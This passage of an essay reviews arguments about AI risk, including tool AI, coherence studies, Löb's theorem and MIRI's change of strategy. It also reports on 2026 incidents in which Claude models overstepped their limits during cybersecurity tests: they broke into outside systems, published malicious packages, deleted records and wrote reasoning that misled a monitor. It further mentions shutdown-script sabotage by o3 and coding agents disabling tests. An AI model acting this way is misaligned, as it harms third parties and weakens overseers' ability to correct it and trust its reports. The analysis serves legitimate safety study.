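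Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a planning program more capable than people would give advice they couldn't check. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. The program must therefore choose what to tell the user, and that choice can go wrong too. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program truthfully replies that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

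That can happen only if the program picks its words for their effect on the world. Karnofsky's tool scores the actions it might recommend and reports the result, but it doesn't score the report itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, later defended this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that advice can be very good without being optimised to get people to accept it. He warned, however, that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

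Yudkowsky's other reply has held up better. He pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. A computer moves data around in its memory without anyone's permission, and a trading program can't wait for a person to approve each order. People stop requiring human approval when the drawbacks of getting human advice outweigh its benefits.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, but he treated this as reckless behaviour to be prevented by security measures. It became the normal business of the industry. ChatGPT began as a tool that wrote text for someone to read. A programmer can turn a language model into an agent with just a short loop that runs the model's text as a command, shows the model the result and asks for the next command. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system needs no built-in utility function and can simply give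 advice, but that did little to keep people from giving it ways to act.

### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of services, such as one that translates, one that designs circuits, and others that develop new services. AI research consists of tasks, so automating them could speed up progress enormously without any single agent that rewrites itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and reaching superintelligence would not require one.

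He also used Bostrom's first thesis to argue against the second. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve a small, bounded goal, and some bounded goals give a machine no reason to gather resources or fight for survival. The robot whose goal is to win one game is an example. Drexler still thought that powerful services could help bad actors, and could help somebody build the dangerous sort of agent he hoped to avoid.

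A critic can reply that somebody has to connect the services. A company that wants a new drug would rather give the whole job to one system that can plan, detect a failure and try something else than run forty programs and carry results between them. That makes the job longer and the goal less bounded.

Later developments partly support both sides. One network now does the work Drexler would have given to separate services, and he didn't expect that to be the natural arrangement. But companies sell that network mostly by the task. A conversation about a tax form, for example, usually ends when the form is finished, and the copy of the model that helped with it doesn't go on to pursue other goals.

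### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In one step, machines become superintelligent and escape human control, which Müller and Cannon thought required general intelligence like that of people, who can ask whether a goal is worth having. In another step, a superintelligent machine may have any goal. This is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. On their view, a machine with only instrumental intelligence might not become superintelligent, and a machine with general intelligence might reconsider making paperclips and decide to do something better.

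They were right that an argument should keep to one meaning throughout. But it isn't clear that a machine needs the richer kind of intelligence to be dangerous. Breaking into a computer or designing a virus takes prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom meant by "intelligence". He had also considered whether moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, and replied that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack that grasp.

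An agent can question a goal without being moved to drop it. People can spend an evening discussing whether their career is pointless and still go to work the next morning.

### Why a language model has no single goal

A language model first learns to predict text written by millions of people. The same network has to continue sermons, ransom notes and recipes, so it learns how people with many different goals write and act. Training scores the model on its predictions, but this doesn't give it the goal of predicting well, any more than natural selection gives people the goal of maximising their number of descendants. A model with prediction as its overriding goal might try to make the world's text more repetitive, and nobody has seen one attempt this. Fine-tuning then makes the model far more likely to act as one sort of character, the helpful assistant, than as the others. The resulting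 model has tendencies, many of them decent, but no single identifiable goal.

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary co-written by Peter Salib, used this to argue that parts of the classic case had become less convincing. In one version of Bostrom's paperclip story, a machine makes exactly a million paperclips and then turns the solar system into equipment for checking its count. The classic argument implies that models should become more like this machine as they get better at reasoning. Models did get much better at reasoning, but none behaved like maximisers.

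The article also questioned whether intermediate goals are as universal as Omohundro thought. Salib had argued in 2024 that an AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals. This extends Omohundro's second step, since a robot with reason to be careful about changing itself sometimes has reason not to change itself at all.

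But imitation is followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards persistence. Suppose a task has three obstacles, and each attempt to get past one has a 30% chance of success. A model that tries each obstacle once finishes 2.7% of its tasks (0.3³). A model that tries up to five times gets past each obstacle 83% of the time and finishes 58%. Training therefore favours the second model, whatever the task is, and over thousands of different tasks it can produce a general habit of not giving up.

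The same pressure can weaken good habits, just as careless scoring can teach a model to cheat. A model that stops to ask whether it may use a password it has found will fail some tasks that another model would complete by using it without asking. No programmer has written "never stop", and the model doesn't have to work out, as the chess robot does, that persistence serves its goal.

### Two views of what comes next

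AI Frontiers expected the second stage to matter. Reasoning models train on problems with checkable answers, much as game-playing programs like AlphaZero do, and those programs often use strategies that people find alien. The article warned that such training might pull models away from human-like goals. But it put more weight on the risk that human-like AIs would also be dangerous, since people fight one another over scarce resources. It proposed giving capable AIs some basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AIs would both have more to gain from cooperating.

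Byrnes, who had defended the idea of a sudden takeoff by a small project, expected something much closer to the chess robot. In "Foom & Doom 2", also from 2025, he argued that language models behave well because they tend to do what their training text shows people doing in the same situation, a peculiarity of how they learn. Human brains don't learn this way. Someone who sees a neighbour eat snails learns that people eat snails, but still decides whether to eat them too.

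Byrnes has in mind a brain-like AI that would learn what brings reward and plan how to get it. He expects such an AI to be ruthless by default. People mostly aren't ruthless, which he attributes to inborn social instincts that nobody yet knows how to write as a reward function.

If Byrnes is right, giving AIs legal rights would not help much. A ruthless machine would keep its contracts while it was weak and break them once that served its goals better. Present models can't show whether he is right, because his argument concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. They do provide some evidence about the middle case, a network that was first trained to imitate people and then trained heavily on long tasks.

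### Are models' preferences coherent?

In February 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then looked for circular preferences like the one through Memphis. If a model picked at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. A single scale of values also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, although nobody had given any of them such a scale.

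This appears to support Omohundro's claim that capable systems become more consistent, but consistent answers to a questionnaire don't show that a model steadily pursues a goal. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people usually rank them. When the researchers asked more open questions, the largest models picked the outcome they had ranked highest only a little over 60% of the time. Later that year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that presenting a question slightly differently can shift the preferences a model states.

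A study of January 2026 by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead. If a powerful AI fails, will it steadily pursue the wrong thing, or will it just be erratic? They split a model's error into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. "Incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Here is a simple version, for a question whose right answer is 100:

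| Answers on two attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

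That is some evidence against the chess robot argument, but the measure can miss a consistent goal. An archer whose arrows scatter widely around the target makes incoherent errors but still has a clear aim. A model could likewise use erratic methods while pursuing the same goal, and something like this happened in the summer's most serious incidents.

### Claude breaks into real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A longer study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident and was more critical of the models.

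All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the setup.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | Mostly as a simulation |
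| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | As part of a copy of the whole internet; it stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user records from a real company and deleted some | As real, but part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and collected passwords | As part of the exercise |

Mythos 5's run shows how intermediate goals can pile up. To get the flag, the model wanted the target's passwords. It planned to steal them with a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. To publish there it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, which cost money. So it went looking for cryptocurrency. Omohundro's robot robbed banks to pay for chess tutors by much the same logic. (Mythos 5 found no money, but eventually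 found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked.)

The model had plenty of evidence that all this was real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that about only 1% of it. When real companies' security scanners installed its package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

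Anthropic also replayed the run with changes. When it added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without these signs. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

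Opus 4.7's behaviour depended instead on whether it had permission. It engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of unaltered replays and in 67% when it saw a record showing a long-established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had, so it had the capacity for reflection that Müller and Cannon cared about. But it raised the question without being asked in only 1.5% of replays.

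### Intent and concealment

Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It faulted the models for reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness about harm. In July the company had more or less accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation. By September it regretted making such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

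Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when it was told that the answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read. Its reasoning also misled another model that Anthropic used as a monitor, which flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions. Neither result proves an intention to deceive, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. But such reasoning can mislead overseers even if the model doesn't know it is misleading. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has given METR, an independent testing organisation, access to the records for a separate investigation.

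The behaviour fits only part of the classic argument. The models went after passwords, accounts and money because these were useful, as instrumental convergence would suggest. They showed no comparable interest in their own survival. The early Opus 4.6 had broken its practice target by accident, which made the task impossible, and it tried to give up eight times. It started attacking outsiders only after a fault in the test had kept it from quitting. (Other tests have found some resistance to being switched off. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions were to allow the shutdown.)

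The clearest sign that Mythos 5 was not a maximiser with a fixed goal was how it responded to a reminder about the limits of the task. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own steps came in between. A machine that calculates which action best serves its utility function shouldn't give an instruction less weight because it is three steps old. Anthropic calls this pattern a "momentum effect", and it looks more like a habit of carrying on than a plan.

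Anthropic couldn't find a single cause. Mild forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of the training episodes it checked for its recent models, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simple explanation that reinforcement learning had rewarded them. However, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the normal models did so in any run.

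Newer models do better in a simulated version of the flag exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so it is hard to tell how they would behave if they said this about a real environment.

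## What became of the plan to prove a mind safe before switching it on?

Anthropic had to look for the causes of its models' break-ins after they happened. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky wanted to work out what a mind would try to do before it was switched on. He expected people to design the mind and write in its goal, so they could choose a design they understood. He called this project Friendly AI.

### Designs that people understand

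Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features a benevolent machine would need. According to the Alignment Forum's short summary, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, the book-length text covers how to build a goal system, not which goals to put in it.

In the 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why design mattered so much. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, or even tell whether it multiplies correctly. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they stick to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can't tell whether an arbitrary structure would hold a 30-ton lorry, but only has to design one bridge that will.

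The chapter also describes a path to catastrophe in which researchers pile up methods that work, without understanding the whole system, and assume the result will be friendly. Yudkowsky complained that neural networks were opaque, and his nightmare was that all the powerful, mature methods would turn out to be useless for building a Friendly AI.

People often told him that a machine able to rewrite its own code would throw out any goal its makers had given it. He answered that it would have no reason to, just as he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. But a machine might still damage its goal by mistake, and small risks add up. Suppose it tests every rewrite, but each rewrite still has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal without being caught. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the goal is intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

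A formal proof avoids this. Chip makers already used such proofs for chips with 155 million transistors. An engineer chose the intermediate steps, one program filled in the details, and a simpler program checked every line. As long as the axioms are consistent and the checker works, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky hoped that a machine could prove each of its own rewrites correct in this way.

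Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, had divided the work into four problems:

1. Find a class of properties that a self-improving machine can provably keep.
2. Given such a property, design a machine that proves it will keep it.
3. Find a reliable way to translate what people intend into such a property.
4. Intend something good.

He knew that solving the first two would not be enough. Suppose programmers prove that a machine will always maximise its "reward channel", meaning a green button attached to it. The machine might redefine the channel as a counter in its own memory and keep adding to it, which would leave the theorem true but useless. He was still trying to figure out how to make the machine check the programmers as well, treating them as a fallible part of the process that produced it, and report anything a person would call a mistake.

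### Löb's theorem

The second problem ran into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a machine that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It is thinking about building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because then the successor wouldn't be any cleverer. It has to reason in general terms:

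1. The successor will do only what it has proved safe.
2. Anything it has proved safe really is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the word "tiling" for an agent that reproduces itself in its successors, as a floor repeats one tile. The trouble is in the second step. Let T be the axioms and rules that both machines use in their proofs, and assume that T covers ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem applies to any statement P:

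> If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Nobody can use T to show that T's proofs of P are trustworthy, except where T proves P anyway. If P is "0 = 1", a consistent T doesn't prove P, so it can't prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931.

The proof is short, and works a bit like the paradox of "this sentence is false":

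1. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel had shown how to make a statement of arithmetic refer to itself like this.
3. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and the two together give P. This reasoning can itself take place inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. Combined with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then P".
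5. But that is L. So T proves L, T also proves that it does, and step 4 then gives P.

For the machine, P is "this action is safe". To approve a successor, it needs the principle for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove all of those actions safe, including the harmful ones. So the machine can't approve a successor that uses the same proof system, even an exact copy of itself.

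There are some partial ways around this:

- Use a weaker successor. If somebody adds to T the axiom that T's proofs are sound, a machine with the stronger system can trust a successor that uses plain T. A hundred such layers allow a hundred generations. But each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving machine needs.
- Check every proof. A machine doesn't have to trust a proof that it can go through line by line. The successor then has to submit each proof before it acts, which slows it down and keeps its predecessor in charge.
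- Settle for high probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would in fact approve successors like themselves. Demski and his co-authors sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

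The third way seems the most promising. The doubt about whether T is consistent is the same in every generation, so it doesn't add up as the small doubts did with the tests. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to one way of building a self-improving machine, but it probably didn't rule out the whole project.

### Goertzel's objection

In an October 2010 essay, Goertzel attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He wrote it after commenters on his blog told him they hoped his own AGI project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. The essay is on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies.

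Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe before switching it on. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. It also needs a precise statement of the goal, but people understand "safe" and "friendly" mostly by intuition. He suspected that any general intelligence running on an affordable computer would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power.

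He also thought proof was unnecessary. He expected machines to approach human intelligence gradually, and thought a sudden takeoff was very unlikely before a machine had clearly matched a highly intelligent person. That would give people time to build artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide what to do next, possibly pausing. He worried more about nasty people misusing early AGIs.

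Three years later the institute, by then called MIRI, answered this kind of objection without mentioning him. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) accepted much of it. Cryptographers call some encryption methods "provably secure", but attackers have broken several of them. Some used information that the proof had left out, such as how much power a chip draws. One four-page proof contained an error that came to light two years later. A proof about an AI could go wrong in the same ways, and "friendly" is harder to define than "secure". MIRI still thought proof gave more confidence than testing alone. It summed up its view by saying that an AI definitely won't work without a proof, but "If we prove it correct, it might work".

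The first half of this slogan is a sensible answer to Goertzel. The second half needs an argument that people won't be able to correct an unproven machine, and MIRI didn't give one there. Goertzel's alternative is closer to what AI companies now do, although he imagined humanity deciding on the next step together, while the companies decide separately and in competition. Working this way has taught them a lot, but Anthropic couldn't fully explain its models' break-ins even after replaying them, so experiments don't easily replace understanding.

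### Proofs and trained networks

Today's language models would be very hard to prove Friendly. Their hand-written code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. An engineer could prove that the code does this correctly, but the proof would reveal nothing about the model's goals. Any goals the model has are in its billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write "wants to help people" as a statement about those. MIRI suggested in 2013 that it might be enough to verify a top layer that controlled the rest of the machine, but an ordinary trained network has no separate layer of that kind.

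Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some for networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. For example, they proved limits on how a network scores its options whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They could do this because people can state that property in terms of distances and speeds.

Others have given up on proving anything about the mind and want proofs about its actions. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had earlier described the ruthless chess robot, proposes requiring "even inscrutable AI systems" to supply a safety proof for each action they recommend. Simple, reliable hardware would check the proof. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the hardware checks each proof directly and its source doesn't have to be trusted.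 In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple proposed a similar approach for ARIA, a British government research funding agency, that would combine proofs with scientific models of the world. In August 2026 ARIA moved this work into another of its research areas.

Writing the proofs has become much easier. In 2005 Yudkowsky accepted that it might take a general AI to write them, and language models now prove very hard theorems. But a proof is only as good as the description of the world it starts from. We can describe a computer well enough to prove that a program never reveals a password, but proving that an email will do no harm would require a mathematical description of the people who read it.

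### How MIRI changed course

MIRI worked on the mathematics of idealised agents for several years. In 2018 it announced that it was also looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to training networks in the usual way. It said it would keep most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it reported that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in this work to make it MIRI's main effort.

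In a post on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" a joke. Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". (The alignment problem is how to make an AI pursue what its makers intend.) A year later, in Time magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

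MIRI followed in January 2024, putting policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That May it adopted the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI answered "moral clarity" when the blogger Scott Alexander, who was handing out grants for AI safety, asked why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals.

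This reversal is less sharp than it looks, because Yudkowsky already feared in 2006 that powerful AI would come from methods nobody understood. By the 2020s he thought that was happening, and he didn't think anyone would find a better method in time.

### Grown, not crafted

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is now "grown, not crafted". Developers can train and run a network without knowing why it works, so they can't look up its goals or put in the ones they want. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the rest of the argument is that training for general ability will give an AI strange goals of its own, that power is useful for nearly any goal, and that people have only one chance to get a superintelligence right.

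The claim about goals is too strong if taken literally. Researchers can read some of what goes on inside a network, and a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot. But nobody can yet inspect a large model and list what it will pursue in a new situation, which is what the proofs were supposed to establish.

Collier's review complains that Yudkowsky kept his conclusions when the technology changed, and Collier thinks the book's argument is inconsistent. If a superintelligence is dangerous however people build it, it shouldn't matter that present AI is grown. If it does matter, the reassuring facts about present AI should count too. These systems learn from human writing, and when they misbehave, the reasons are often familiar. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", tried to break up a journalist's marriage,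 but by 2025 such outbursts had become very rare.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Harms agreed that the argument doesn't depend on any particular architecture, and thought the book discussed language models because readers know them and because they show how little their makers understand. Harms also denied that present methods work well, citing chatbots that feed users' delusions and coding agents that quietly switch off tests.

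Collier and Harms also disagreed about what the old argument was. Collier thought it was that an AI's values would suddenly shift while it improved itself. As Harms remembered it, the argument was that nobody knew how to write the right values, or a process that would find them. Yudkowsky's 2005 list supports both accounts, since two of its four problems are about keeping a goal and the other two are about choosing one.

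In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier admitted that she had overstated how much the book relies on an intelligence explosion. She would agree with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, but she objects to the certainty. She argued that the book needs a very large gap between present AI and the first dangerous AI to show that nothing people learn from present AI can save them. Harms had compared the situation to having only one chance to deflect an asteroid, where lessons from earlier space missions help but don't provide a second chance. Collier replied that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on what people and other AIs do to stop it.

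Collier's complaint about the unchanged conclusion is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. Around 2000 he believed that a superintelligence would do what is right of its own accord, but by 2006 he no longer expected even a crafted mind to be safe by default. He thought people had a chance of making a mind safe if they crafted it, but not if they piled up opaque methods. So in his view, the move to trained systems took away that chance without reducing the danger.

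But the main reason to expect a bad goal is no longer that the makers of a crafted mind might write it wrongly, but that training might produce a goal nobody chose or noticed. Experiments on how often this happens have had mixed results so far. Most models usually do what their users mean, but some cheat in more than half of their test runs. This is enough to make the danger serious, but Collier is right that it doesn't come close to showing that everyone will die.

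### A remedy for trained machines

The remedy Yudkowsky and Soares now propose makes sense only for trained machines. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected little from controls on supercomputers, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop" and the main thing missing was knowledge. In their 2025 book, he and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight of them cost over $200,000, and Collier noted that the largest training runs used tens of thousands. She thought governments couldn't enforce such a policy and that it would wreck the world economy. Harms answered that hardly anyone keeps such chips at home, and that people could keep using the AI they already had.

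A limit of eight chips would not stop someone from running a brilliant program on an old desktop, but it would stop anyone from training a giant neural network, at least for a while. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, as it did in the early 2020s, then after about seven years eight chips could do work that once took 20,000. The proposed treaty would also halt research, and this possibility is a good reason to do so.
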